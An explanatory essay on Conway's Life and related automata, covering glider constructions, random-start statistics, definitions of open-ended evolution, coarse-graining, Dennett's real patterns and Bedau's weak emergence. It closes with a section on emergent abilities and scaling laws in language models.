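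Each extra bit doubles the starting distance, so the number of cells between the gliders has over 500,000 digits. Because no existing program can simulate a pattern that large, the demonstration took 28 of the bits from the distance and the rest from added streams of spaceships. It tested the recipe and the clean-up. The claim about 15 gliders alone rests on the fact that the added bits have the same effect as bits from the distance.

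No constructor can build certain patterns. Some have no possible previous state, so they can exist only as part of the starting state. *29-year-old Conway conjecture settled* (2022) also describes a finite pattern, found by the mathematicians Ilkka Törmä and Ville Salo, that can appear in a given place only if it was already there one step earlier, and therefore from the beginning.

Even within these limits, the range of possible objects is infinite, but a constructor only carries out a design already present in the starting pattern. To build each new object with the 15 gliders, people have to work out a new set of distances.

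### What random starts do

Conway's rule makes all these machines possible, but random starts very rarely produce them. Large random grids die down to a thin scatter of ash. Cornu and Hilhorst found that, once the activity is nearly over, the surplus of live cells above the final level falls by about 63 per cent every 1,800 steps on all grids more than about 180 cells wide. Correlations between cells fade over a distance of about 50 cells, so a large random grid behaves much like many small ones side by side.

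A bigger grid takes longer to settle because there are more places where a last patch of activity could persist. By Cornu and Hilhorst's formula, doubling the width adds only about 2,500 steps. For a grid a million cells wide, the formula gives a typical settling time of about 33,000 steps, although they tested it only up to a width of 512.

Simulations that begin with anywhere from 15 to 75 per cent of the cells alive end at the same density. Gibbs and Stauffer, who ran grids of up to 40 billion cells in 1997, got the same value to three decimal places from grids that started half full. In 1989 the physicists Bak, Chen and Creutz claimed that Life organises itself into a critical state, in which a small disturbance can set off changes of any size. Later measurements contradicted this, showing that Life is close to such a state but that its disturbances die out.

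New objects keep turning up in Goucher's census, Catagolue, which by early 2022 was testing more than a trillion random starts a day. But its software runs each small start only until it stabilises, then moves on to another. The new objects come from running more starts, so they give no reason to think that a single start would keep producing them.

The answer is less certain for grids too large for any computer to simulate. An infinite random grid would contain universal constructors and self-copying machines, some with plenty of empty space around them. LifeWiki's *Soup* notes that ash may not be the final state there. If some very rare pattern could copy itself, spread in all directions and survive collisions with ash, its descendants might come to dominate the grid. Nobody knows whether such a pattern exists.

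Enthusiasts have also studied infinite grids with almost no live cells. At first these contain mostly blocks and blinkers, in a ratio of about two to one. Much later, switch engines and other simple growing patterns dominate, because they have so much empty space to fill. LifeWiki's *Nick Gotts* reports that Gotts showed structures can then form from interactions between simpler ones. The long-term fate of these grids is unknown.

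### A definition based on changing rules

Researchers in artificial life, who build systems with some of the properties of living things, call the production of new structures without limit open-ended evolution, but they have not agreed on a definition. *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms* (Adams, Zenil and colleagues, 2016) proposed one that can be tested on small automata.

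They start from the fact that a finite deterministic system must eventually repeat itself, as Life does on a finite grid. A row of *w* two-state cells under a fixed rule repeats within 2ʷ steps, which is 128 steps for a row of seven. Adams and colleagues then consider a system in two parts, which they call an organism and an environment, and define two properties of the organism:

- Its evolution is unbounded if its sequence of states, or its sequence of rules, takes longer to repeat than this limit for an isolated system of the same size.
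- It shows innovation if no isolated system of the same size, running under any one fixed rule, could produce its sequence of states.

An organism with both properties counts as open-ended. In the experiments, each organism was a ring of three to seven cells that followed one of the 256 elementary rules at each step. Adams and colleagues compared three ways of changing that rule.

In the state-dependent version, the organism's new rule depends on its state, its current rule and the state of the environment, a second row of cells with a fixed rule. A program counts how often each combination of three neighbouring cells occurs in each row. If a combination is present in the organism and at least as frequent there as in the environment, the rule's output for that combination flips. Suppose the organism uses Rule 30, whose outputs are 00011110, and only the combination 101 meets this condition.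 The third output changes from 0 to 1, which gives 00111110, or Rule 62.

In the environment-driven version, the environment has eight cells, and its state is the number of the organism's next rule. In the random version, there is no second row, and each of the rule's eight outputs has a 50 per cent chance of flipping at every step.

The table shows the percentage of sampled runs that were open-ended. For the state-dependent version, the environment had the same width as the organism.

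| Width of organism | State-dependent | Environment-driven | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.02 | 42.47 | 7.42 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 11.54 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 3.41 | 10.43 | 2.76 |
| 6 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.0052 |
| 7 | 1.06 | 0.70 | 0.00047 |

State-dependent rules did best only at a width of seven. Adams and colleagues still consider them the best mechanism, because the other two become less effective as the organism gets larger. Neither of those two produced any open-ended runs at a width of eight. State-dependent organisms also did better in larger environments. When the environment was two and a half times as wide as the organism, 5.34 per cent of runs were open-ended at a width of seven. This was still down from 28.14 per cent at a width of three, and five very small widths are weak evidence for a trend.

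Adams and colleagues conclude that open-ended evolution is a general property of systems whose rules change over time. Their definition of innovation counts only behaviour that no fixed rule produces, so no system with a fixed rule can meet it, however varied its behaviour. They intended this, and they class Rule 30, which keeps generating new patterns on an open grid, as a trivial case. Life also has a fixed rule, so it would fail even if an infinite random grid filled up with evolving machines. The experiments provide evidence about which kinds of changing rule work better, but not that a fixed rule prevents novelty, because the definition settled the result for fixed rules in advance.

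Whether a rule counts as fixed or changing also depends on where we draw the system's boundary. In the state-dependent version, the organism's rule changes, but the procedure that changes it stays the same. If we treat the organism's cells, its current rule and the environment's cells as one large state, the whole system has a fixed rule. With two rows of seven cells, it has 2⁷ × 2⁸ × 2⁷ possible states, or about 4.2 million, and must repeat within that many steps. Since Life is universal, a Life pattern could run the same experiment, including the organism. Adams and colleagues accept that, on their definition, only part of a system can be open-ended. A neural network's rule also changes under a fixed procedure during training.

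### A definition based on rising complexity

Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2018) take a different approach, which allows fixed rules. In *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence*, they consider systems with infinitely many possible states and ask whether the complexity of those states keeps rising.

The answer depends on how one measures complexity. A common measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string of digits. By this measure, a program that counts 1, 2, 3, ... is open-ended, because there are only finitely many short programs and the count eventually reaches numbers that only longer and longer programs can output. Random strings score highest, because the shortest way to describe them is usually to write them out.

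Hernández-Orozco and colleagues therefore use three measures that give low scores to both random and very regular strings:

- Sophistication splits a nearly shortest description of a string into a program, which captures the string's structure, and the data that the program needs. Only the length of the program counts. A million coin tosses need a million digits of data, but the program has only to print them, so their sophistication is low.
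- Coarse sophistication works similarly, but adds a penalty when the description is longer than it needs to be.
- Busy beaver logical depth is high if every short program for the string takes an extremely long time to run.

They then define strong open-ended evolution, which requires the complexity of the states to rise without limit and without falling much along the way. The counting program fails this test because simple numbers, such as powers of ten, keep turning up among the complicated ones.

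Their main theorem is about systems that adapt to an environment. A system counts as adapted at a given time if a short program could work out the environment from the system's state. Suppose that this happens at infinitely many times, and that the adapted states show strong open-ended evolution by one of the three measures. The theorem shows that no program can then compute the list of adapted times. In outline, the proof for sophistication goes like this:

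1. Suppose there were such a program. Given a number *i*, it would compute the *i*-th time at which the system is adapted.
2. We could then reconstruct the system's state at that time from *i* alone, by computing the time and running the system up to it. The program that does this has the same length for every *i*.
3. Infinitely many numbers *i* are random, in the sense that no description of them is much shorter than their digits. For these, the fixed program together with *i* is close to the shortest description of the state.
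4. All the structure in this description is in the fixed program, and *i* is only data. The sophistication of the state is therefore low at infinitely many adapted times. It can grow at most about as fast as the logarithm of the logarithm of *i*, which is extremely slow.
5. Strong open-ended evolution rules out such repeated falls, so the program in step 1 can't exist.

According to the theorem, strong open-ended evolution requires undecidability. The fate of Life's patterns is undecidable, but this does not prove that Life is open-ended. The undecidability result covers all finite patterns together, while open-endedness concerns the history of a particular system, and even a universal computer can run a program that prints the same digit forever.

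The argument also limits any single Life pattern. A program can compute every step of the pattern's history, so if the history never repeats, the pattern's complexity must keep dropping back to a low level. Strong open-ended evolution could appear only in a selection of the steps, and no program could make that selection.

It is also unclear whether any system that a computer could run has the property. The paper's only example adapts the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's model of evolution, in which programs compete to produce ever larger numbers. Finding the next state requires solving the halting problem, so no computer can run it. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues conjecture that their theorem holds for every suitable measure of complexity, but they acknowledge that a known method for generating complex strings may contradict the conjecture.

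### Could a small region take over a random grid?

Neither definition settles whether something in Life could spread through ash. In 2021 the AI alignment researcher Alex Flint asked a question that depends on this. On a square grid 10³⁰ cells wide, we choose the starting state of every cell in a corner region 10²⁰ cells wide, and the rest of the grid starts out random. Can we choose the corner so that the whole grid looks like a giant smiley face after 10⁶⁰ steps?

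The corner makes up only one part in 10²⁰ of the grid, and we have to design it without seeing the rest. Flint refined the question to avoid trivial answers. The picture only has to be approximately right, because the corner has far fewer possible states than the whole grid and so can't produce most exact results. The design also doesn't have to succeed every time, because the random region could happen to contain a machine that pushes the grid toward a different result.

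Flint suggested that an artificial intelligence built out of Life cells might be able to control a region much larger than itself by sensing its surroundings and acting on what it found. He also proposed that any pattern with this ability must work through something like perception, thought and action.

Critics replied that the task may need no intelligence. The random region soon settles into ash, which is much the same everywhere. If ash can be cleared reliably, a designer could work out the method in advance and build it into the corner. The machine would then follow a fixed plan to clear one area after another, copy itself and place blocks. If ash can't be cleared reliably, an intelligent machine would fail too. Critics also pointed out that bacteria and trees have transformed the Earth without planning to. Flint accepted that such organisms have the kind of growing influence he meant.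 That concession weakens his proposal considerably, unless perception and thought are defined broadly enough to include what bacteria do.

Both sides agree that ash is a serious obstacle. Most machines in Life stop working if a single stray cell touches them. A sceptical reply in *Brief question about Conway's Game of Life and AI* argues that no known structure is robust, since even eaters absorb gliders only from certain directions. On that view, a machine would need a large safe area at the start and could move through the debris only very slowly. Ash can also contain hidden dangers. If an eater is blocking the stream from a glider gun, removing the eater releases the gliders.

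Experiments by Life enthusiasts have since made ash-clearing look more plausible. About a year after Flint's question, Greene judged a workable method much more likely than before, though still unproven. He thought it could be reliable enough for a very slow machine to draw the smiley face in more than 99 per cent of cases. The 15-glider construction also clears enormous trails of debris, using spaceships that delete objects as they pass. Those trails are much easier to clear than random ash because they are regular and the designers knew what they contained.

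If such a machine is possible, an infinite random grid would contain copies of it that formed by chance, and they would spread through the ash around them. These copies would be so rare that no simulation could be expected to show one, so the ash in every experiment so far is consistent with the machine being either possible or impossible.

### Steering patterns in Lenia

Researchers have also begun to train software to find and control moving patterns by intervening while an automaton runs. Cvjetko, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *The Artificial Experimentalist*, do this in Lenia, a continuous relative of Life. A Lenia cell can have any value from 0 to 1, and its neighbourhood is a disk rather than eight cells. At each step, every cell takes a weighted average *u* of the values in its disk and calculates

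growth = 2 exp(−(*u* − *μ*)² / 2*σ*²) − 1

Here *μ* is the average at which cells grow fastest, and *σ* sets how far the average can be from *μ* before cells shrink. The growth is 1 when *u* equals *μ* and close to −1 when *u* is far from it. The cell adds a tenth of this number to its value, and any result below 0 becomes 0, while any result above 1 becomes 1. A cell at 0.5 therefore rises to 0.6 if *u* equals *μ*, and falls to about 0.4 if its surroundings are very crowded or empty.

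Lenia has compact, self-sustaining patterns called solitons. The best known is the orbium, which glides across the grid indefinitely, as a glider does in Life. When Cvjetko and colleagues added small random patches to an orbium, some patches made it turn, and others dissolved it, made it spread over the whole grid or changed it into a new stable soliton.

Their system, CARL, learns by trial and error which disturbances have a desired effect. At the start of each trial it chooses a goal, such as a direction of travel. At every step it raises or lowers the values of a few cells based on the current grid, and then Lenia's rule updates the whole grid. Rewards for progress towards the goal gradually improve its choices. After training, CARL created stable solitons under a wide range of Lenia rules, more often than simpler methods did. It could also change the direction of existing solitons with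 only a few interventions. People guided solitons through mazes by giving CARL directions, which it turned into changes to individual cells.

CARL acts from outside the grid and can change cells in ways that Lenia's rule would not. Flint's machine could not do this, since it would have to consist of Life cells and obey Life's rule. CARL's success is therefore evidence that a small amount of well-targeted interference can produce and control many different patterns, but it doesn't show whether Lenia or Life would keep producing them without interference.

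## Can unpredictable behaviour still be understood at a larger scale?

Unpredictable behaviour can sometimes be understood at a larger scale. Even when there is no quick way to work out the state of every cell of an automaton a million steps ahead, larger units such as blocks of cells or gliders may follow a simple rule of their own. A description of those units leaves out detail, which in some cases includes everything of interest.

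Physicists depend on large-scale descriptions. Nobody can follow every molecule in a gas, and physicists seldom need that much detail, because the gas's pressure and temperature obey simple laws. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld tried the same approach on cellular automata to see whether it would work even for computationally irreducible ones, which allow no shortcut to the exact state of every cell.

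### How to coarse-grain an automaton

Coarse-graining means replacing a detailed description by one with fewer variables that still follows a rule of its own. For a row of cells, the method has three steps:

1. Divide the row into blocks of *N* cells.
2. Choose a map *P* that turns each block into a single coarse cell. Some different blocks must get the same value, or the new description would be as detailed as the old one.
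3. Look for a rule *g* that does to the coarse cells in one step what the original rule *f* does in *N* steps.

In symbols, this equation must hold for every starting row *a*:

*P*(*f*ᴺ(*a*)) = *g*(*P*(*a*))

On the left, we run the original automaton for *N* steps and then apply *P*. On the right, we apply *P* first and then run the new rule for one step. If the two results always agree, we can discard the detail at the start and still predict the coarse cells. One coarse step covers *N* ordinary steps because an influence can travel at most *N* cells in that time, which is the width of a block. A block's next value can therefore depend only on itself and its two neighbours.

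### Rule 90 by hand

In Rule 90, a cell's next state is the XOR (⊕) of its two neighbours, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. The order of the terms doesn't matter, and *x* ⊕ *x* is always 0, so any term that appears twice cancels out.

If five neighbouring cells have the values *v*, *w*, *x*, *y*, *z*, then after one step the second cell is *v* ⊕ *x* and the fourth is *x* ⊕ *z*. After two steps, the middle cell is the XOR of those two values, *v* ⊕ *x* ⊕ *x* ⊕ *z*, which equals *v* ⊕ *z* because the two *x* terms cancel. Two steps of Rule 90 therefore replace each cell with the XOR of the cells two places to its left and right.

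Now group the cells into pairs, and let *P* be the XOR of the two cells in a pair. Suppose three neighbouring pairs are (*p*, *q*), (*r*, *s*) and (*t*, *u*). After two steps, *r* has become *p* ⊕ *t* and *s* has become *q* ⊕ *u*. The new value of the middle pair is

(*p* ⊕ *t*) ⊕ (*q* ⊕ *u*) = (*p* ⊕ *q*) ⊕ (*t* ⊕ *u*)

This is the XOR of the old values of the pairs on either side, so the pairs obey Rule 90 as well. Here is an example in which every cell outside the picture is 0:

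```
          cells                  XOR of each pair
step 0    00 01 10 11 01 00      0 1 1 0 1 0
step 1    00 11 10 11 00 10
step 2    01 10 10 11 11 01      1 1 1 0 0 1
```

Applying Rule 90 directly to 0 1 1 0 1 0 gives 1 1 1 0 0 1 in one step. The twelve cells can be filled in 64 ways that give the same pair values at step 0, and all 64 give the same pair values at step 2.

We can then group the pairs into pairs, and so on. With blocks of 1,024 cells, one coarse step covers 1,024 ordinary steps, but we know only whether each block has an odd or even number of live cells. Israeli and Goldenfeld generalize this to additive rules, in which a cell's next state is the remainder when a weighted sum of nearby states is divided by *S*, the number of possible states. If *S* is prime, blocks of *S* cells obey the original rule when *P* adds up each block's states and again takes the remainder.

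Other maps can fail. Suppose *P* gives 1 only when both cells in a pair are alive. The pairs 00 00 00 have the coarse values 0 0 0, and the middle pair stays 00, which has the value 0. The pairs 10 00 01 have the same coarse values, but their middle pair becomes 11, which has the value 1. The same coarse row therefore leads to two different outcomes, so no rule *g* exists for this map.

### A search over 256 rules

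Israeli and Goldenfeld tried to coarse-grain all 256 elementary automata. For blocks of two, three and four cells, they tested every way of mapping block states to 0 or 1, except the two maps that give all blocks the same value. A block of four cells has 16 possible states, which allows 65,534 such maps, and a block of five allows more than four billion. They therefore also used a second method, which merges two block states and then any others that the equation requires. This method often produces coarse cells with far more than two states.

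Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse versions of 240 of the 256 rules, including some from each of Wolfram's four classes. The 16 exceptions were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, and the versions of each that swap left and right, 0 and 1, or both. Most of these rules produce random-looking behaviour, but Rule 154 and its relatives belong to class 2, so a rule can be hard to coarse-grain even when its behaviour is simple. They didn't know whether the 16 rules have no coarse version or just need larger blocks.

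Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, extended the search for coarse versions among the elementary rules to blocks of seven cells. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible maps at that size. Their program could search them on a laptop because it chose each map's values one at a time and abandoned the map as soon as it broke the equation. They found 56 new cases, all with blocks of five or six cells, but none for the 16 rules. In more than half of these cases, the coarse rule is trivial because it puts every cell into the same state after one step.

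The physicists' longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, argues that nearly every automaton has a coarse version if the blocks are large enough. A table of what every combination of large blocks turns into would be enormous, but it would also be very regular, because a short program can generate it from the original rule. They conjecture that this regularity makes a suitable map easier to find. With two-cell blocks, they could coarse-grain about a third of the elementary rules, but only about one in 16 million random tables of the same size. This is good evidence that regularity helps, but they have no proof, and some of their evidence for larger blocks counts only trivial coarse rules.

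### What the coarse rule can and can't tell us

Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic on a one-lane road. Each 1 is a car, which moves one place to the right if that place is empty. Grouping the cells into blocks of two and counting the cars in each block gives a coarse automaton with three states. These correspond roughly to what most people would want to know about a road: whether it is empty, flowing freely or jammed.

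Rule 146 produces patterns that look random. But if we group its cells into blocks of three and let *P* give 1 only when all three are alive, the coarse rule is Rule 128, in which a cell is alive at the next step only if it and both its neighbours are alive now. Under Rule 128, solid stretches of live cells shrink steadily from both ends, so we can predict how Rule 146's large solid stretches will shrink without running it. Changing a single cell outside these stretches can alter the detailed pattern over an ever wider area without changing the coarse row, so we can't use the coarse rule to predict those changes.

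Rule 110 is the most important case because it is universal. Israeli and Goldenfeld found two kinds of coarse version of it. The first keeps most of the states. A block of six cells has 64 possible states, and they could merge only two of these, leaving 63. With blocks of twelve cells, they could remove 1,131 of the 4,096 states, about 28 per cent, and the resulting automaton is as complex as the original.

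The second coarse version keeps almost no information. Rule 110 never produces the block 01010, because a cell becomes 0 only if it and its neighbours were 111, 100 or 000. The outputs 0, 1, 0 can therefore come only from the cells 11100. For the next output to be 1, the cell after those must be 1. The next group of three then begins with 01, which always gives 1, so the final 0 is impossible. If *P* gives 1 for the block 01010 and 0 for every other block, the coarse row is all 0s after one step and stays that way. We can predict this row forever, but we learn from it only that 01010 hasn't appeared, which we already knew.

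Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude that irreducibility is a poor measure of how complex a physical system is, since an irreducible system can still have predictable large-scale behaviour. Rule 110 supports this only weakly. They also describe an artificial automaton in which each cell holds a letter that follows Rule 110 and a digit that follows Rule 128. Ignoring the letters leaves Rule 128, which is predictable. This proves that a universal system can have a coarse version that is predictable and not quite trivial, but the predictable digits play no part in the computation.

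A third example uses a universal automaton with 14 states per cell, designed by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik, who left part of its rule table open. When Israeli and Goldenfeld filled the gaps with instructions to leave the cell unchanged, they found a four-state coarse version in which nothing ever changes. It shows the positions of three kinds of lasting structure in the original. This is more informative than the missing block in Rule 110, but it doesn't help predict the result of a computation.

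### Dennett's argument that gliders are real

A coarse-graining of this kind has to be exactly right for every starting row. Descriptions of Life in terms of gliders don't meet that standard, because gliders sometimes run into things. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that gliders are real all the same. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, was mainly interested in whether people's beliefs are real or only a convenient way of talking, and used Life as a simpler case. His argument goes roughly like this:

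1. Prediction succeeds only where there is some order to exploit. Nothing is predictable in complete randomness.
2. Data are random if no exact description of them is shorter than the bit map, which lists the state of every element.
3. Data therefore contain a pattern if some description is shorter than the bit map, whether or not anyone has thought of it. Such a pattern is real.
4. We can describe a Life grid more briefly by its gliders, eaters and other objects than by its cells, and we can use this description to predict what will happen.
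5. Gliders are therefore real patterns.

Consider a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells that contains only a glider. Recording the state of every cell takes a million bits. Once we have defined a glider, we can describe the same grid with 20 bits for the glider's position and 4 for its direction and which of its four stages it is in. To find the glider 400 steps later, we move it 100 cells along its diagonal. Applying Conway's rule to the whole grid would take 400 million cell updates.

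Under premise 3, a grid does not count as a pattern just because we can give it a short name, such as F, and send only the name. Dennett's reason is that a system of names has to cover every possible case. There are 2⁹⁰⁰ different pictures with 900 black or white dots, so giving each its own name takes 900 bits, the same as the bit map.

### The price in errors

A description in terms of gliders is short partly because it leaves out exceptions. Dennett points out that general statements about gliders need a word like "usually" or a clause such as "provided nothing encroaches". If two gliders meet, the prediction that each will carry straight on is wrong. We can add a list of collisions and their results, which makes the description longer, or keep it short and accept some wrong predictions.

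Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, shows how to weigh length against errors. We add the number of bits in the description to the number of bits needed to correct it, and prefer the smallest total. His example is the string 0110111001101110, with a simplified count of one bit for each wrong digit:

| Description | Length | Errors | Total |
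|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat 01 eight times | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Repeat 01101111 twice | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Write out the whole string | 16 | 0 | 16 |

The second description is the best of the three even though it gets two digits wrong. Repeating 01101110 twice would be better still, with a total of 8 and no errors. So a description with a low total is useful, but a better one may still exist.

This suggests an objection to Dennett. If someone finds a more accurate description, perhaps the cruder one never described anything real. Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next item in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and treats its failures as noise. Brown finds some order in the noise, makes fewer mistakes, and tells Jones that his pattern is a mere appearance. Jones replies that Brown's method takes far more work, while his own is making him just as rich, and that he would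 be broke if his pattern were an illusion.

Dennett sides with Jones and argues that two different patterns in the same data can be equally real. In Life, the cell-by-cell description is never wrong, but it can take too much computation to use. His reply is a convincing defence of gliders, because tracking them lets us predict a great deal with very little effort. But much less useful patterns also count as real on his definition. For example, 01010 never appears after the first step of Rule 110, so we need to allow for only 31 possible five-cell blocks instead of 32, which can shorten a description by just under one per cent. Showing that a pattern is real therefore doesn't show that it explains much.

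Larger-scale descriptions can also greatly reduce the calculation needed to make a prediction. Dennett imagines a computer built in Life, covering about ten trillion cells, that plays chess against itself. Someone who knew only the cells would have to calculate trillions of them over hundreds of thousands of steps to find out what happens next. Someone who knew that it was a computer could work out its next state from its program, and someone who knew that it played chess could look for a good move. This last method takes the least calculation but is the riskiest, because the program may play badly, and stray debris could break the machine in the middle of a game. It is also the easiest to miss, since Dennett thinks that an observer would learn almost nothing from the dots without already suspecting that they might be a chess computer.

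### Bedau's weak emergence

In *Weak Emergence*, the philosopher Mark Bedau (1997) considers a system made of small parts whose states change according to a rule. He calls a large-scale state of the system weakly emergent if we can derive it from the rule and the starting conditions, but only by simulation. In Life, a simulation applies Conway's rule to every cell at every step.

Weak emergence involves nothing mysterious, because we must be able to derive the state. Bedau contrasts it with strong emergence, in which a whole has causal powers that don't come from its parts, and argues that science has found no use for strong emergence. Results that are easy to see in advance don't count as weakly emergent either, since the state must be derivable only by simulation. For example, if a rule makes every cell alive at the next step, nothing is weakly emergent, because we know the whole future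 immediately.

Bedau's main example is the R-pentomino, the five-cell pattern that takes 1,103 steps to settle. He counts the end of its growth as weakly emergent because nobody knows how to tell that the growth will stop except by running the pattern. But his definition requires that no shortcut exist, even an undiscovered one, so a being that could calculate at any speed would still have to go through all the steps. This makes the definition hard to apply with confidence. Nobody has proved that the R-pentomino has no shortcut, and if someone finds one, the end of its growth was never weakly emergent.

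Some philosophers object that the definition is about the limits of what we can work out rather than about the world. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* attributes this criticism to Jessica Wilson, among others, and offers an interpretation meant to avoid it. In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, Bedau replies that the limits apply to any possible calculation by any possible device. He also accepts that weak emergence comes in degrees, including a slightly weaker kind that covers properties we could derive without simulation in principle but not in practice.

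### A shortcut or no shortcut?

Dennett's test suggests a different meaning for emergence, in which large-scale behaviour is emergent if a shorter description still predicts it. Gładziejewski notes that philosophers have used real patterns to support weakly emergentist accounts of how the large and small scales are related. But the meaning Dennett's test suggests conflicts with Bedau's, under which behaviour is emergent only if predicting it requires a simulation.

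Some features of an automaton can be predictable even if others are not. Perhaps only a simulation can give the exact cells of Rule 146, but we can predict its large solid stretches without one. The same prediction, made to the same accuracy, can't both require a simulation and be possible without one.

Rejecting Bedau's requirement of irreducibility doesn't commit anyone to the view that emergence means compression. *Emergence in artificial life* (Gershenson, 2022) drops the requirement and defines emergence as information that is present at one scale but not at another. Gershenson's measure of emergence is highest for something like a series of fair coin tosses, which has no shorter description.

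The difference is easiest to see with specific questions about Life:

| Question | Do we have to simulate this start? | Does a shorter description predict the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Where will a lone glider be after a million steps? | No | Yes |
| How many gliders will a gun have fired by then? | Only for one cycle | Yes |
| Which objects will a random start leave, and where? | As far as anyone knows | None is known |
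| What share of a large random grid will be alive once it settles? | No, but people learned the figure by simulating other starts | Yes |

### A lone glider

After four steps, a glider has the same shape one cell further along its diagonal. Conway's rule is the same everywhere on the grid, so this repeats every four steps, and after a million steps the glider has moved 250,000 cells. Predicting its position requires simulating only the first four steps. Bedau accepts that we can derive the exact future of such patterns without running them. The glider's path is therefore not weakly emergent, but it is an excellent example of emergence on the compression view, and many people would give the glider as their first example.

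### A glider gun

A gun repeats too, so one full cycle is enough to predict everything it will do on an otherwise empty grid. Gosper's gun, for example, fires 100,000 gliders in three million steps.

Bedau nevertheless describes being a glider gun as a weakly emergent property. His example is a gun that fires every 46 steps. A certain cell in the path of its gliders is alive for four steps each time one passes, and then dead for 42. But this description gives us a shortcut for finding the cell's state at any later time. We divide the number of steps since the first glider reached the cell by 46, and the cell is alive if the remainder is 0, 1, 2 or 3. After a million steps the remainder is 6, so the cell is dead.

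Bedau's claim still partly holds. We may well need to simulate one cycle to find out that an unfamiliar pattern is a gun, but we don't need to do so to predict what a known gun will do later. In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau endorses the idea that the work needed to predict a weakly emergent system grows roughly in proportion to how far ahead we look, but for a known gun that work hardly grows.

Bedau also compares a gun with a mass of debris that happens to send out six evenly spaced gliders. The only explanation for the debris's gliders is the history of all the individual cells. The gun's gliders can also be explained by the fact that guns always fire evenly spaced gliders. The gun would have produced another six if something had destroyed the first six, and many other arrangements of cells would have done the same. Bedau argues that such regularities reveal a real large-scale structure, which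 the accidental stream lacks. He comes close to Dennett here, because the word "gun" is a short description that lets us predict many cases correctly.

### A random start

Random starting patterns fit Bedau's definition best. Bedau asks whether a pattern will produce a glider within 100 steps, and whether that glider will then survive for at least 12 more. We can answer at once for an empty grid or a lone glider, but for most random patterns we have to run the simulation. He shows one that had a glider by step 26 and another that still had none by step 115.

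On the compression view, the answer is mixed. If each cell has a 30 per cent chance of starting alive, no method can describe the starting grid in fewer than about 0.88 bits per cell on average. Once a large grid has settled into ash, with about 2.87 per cent of its cells alive, 0.19 bits per cell are enough, and fewer if we list the blocks and blinkers as objects. The final state therefore has a much shorter description than the start, but nobody knows how to get that description without running the grid. Dennett's argument depends on the description being useful for prediction as well as short.

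The overall statistics of a grid are easier to predict than its exact pattern. Anyone who knows the density at which earlier large grids settled can predict the density of a new one without running it. Bedau allows for statistical laws like this, such as one giving the probability that a random start soon produces a glider, but says people can generally discover them only by observing many simulations.

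In *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence*, Schmickl (2022) found the same difficulty when he tried to predict Life's large-scale behaviour. Simple large-scale models worked well after he fitted them to simulation data. A model that started from the behaviour of individual cells failed badly, and so did one at an intermediate scale.

A short calculation shows how such a prediction can go wrong. Suppose that each cell is alive with probability *p*, independently of all the others. Conway's rule then gives the probability that a cell is alive at the next step as

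28*p*³(1 − *p*)⁵(3 − *p*)

If we assume that cells in Life are independent of each other, we would expect the fraction of live cells to rise from 0.3 to 0.34 after one step and soon settle at about 0.37. That is about 13 times the fraction in large random grids once they settle. The calculation is wrong because live cells don't stay independent. They gather into blocks, blinkers and other objects with empty space between them.

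## What is an emergent capability in a language model, and can it be foreseen?

Most researchers call a language model's ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They can sometimes foresee such an ability a short way ahead, but not reliably. Researchers disagree about whether a sudden rise in a test score should count as emergence.

### Abilities that appear as models grow

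In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) proposed this definition after surveying tests on which models scored near the level of guessing until they reached a certain size, and then scored well above it. Anyone who had extended the trend from the smaller models would have predicted no rise. The definition is still in use, although *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers dispute that the rise is sudden.

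The best-known example of an emergent capability is three-digit addition by OpenAI's GPT-3 models. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) report in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 per cent of the sums right. A model with 13 billion got 8 per cent right, and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent.

This was surprising because a model's overall skill at predicting text improves very steadily. Researchers measure that skill by the loss, which depends on the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss for one token is −ln *p*, so it is 0.69 if *p* was 0.5 and 0.11 if *p* was 0.9. The average loss closely follows a formula called a scaling law, which *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) gives in its most widely used form:

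loss = *e* + *a*/*N*^α + *b*/*D*^β

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the amount of training text. Researchers find the formula's other numbers by fitting it to models they have already trained, and can then estimate a larger model's loss before training it. Ganguli and colleagues compare the loss to a seasonal average and a single ability to the weather on one day. Addition makes up a tiny part of everything a model predicts, so the model's ability to add can change abruptly while its average loss barely changes.

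The size at which an ability appears also varies between families of models. Wei and colleagues report that GPT-3 needed 13 billion parameters to do three-digit arithmetic, while Google's LaMDA needed 68 billion. Even a model's developers can misjudge the effect of making it larger. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on one version of a test about the meanings of words in context, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be the cause. Google's PaLM, which had a similar design and 540 billion parameters, later scored above chance on the same test.

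### Is the jump in the model or in the test?

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps come mostly from the way researchers mark the answers. Suppose that an answer is ten tokens long, and that the model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that the whole answer is right is *p*¹⁰, while the average number of wrong tokens is 10(1 − *p*):

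| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.7 | 3% | 3 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

Raising accuracy from 0.5 to 0.7 removes two in every five errors but barely changes the score on a test that accepts only perfect answers. Further improvement then seems sudden. Small tests make this worse, because a model with a 0.1 per cent chance of a perfect answer will most likely score zero on 100 questions and look completely unable to do the task.

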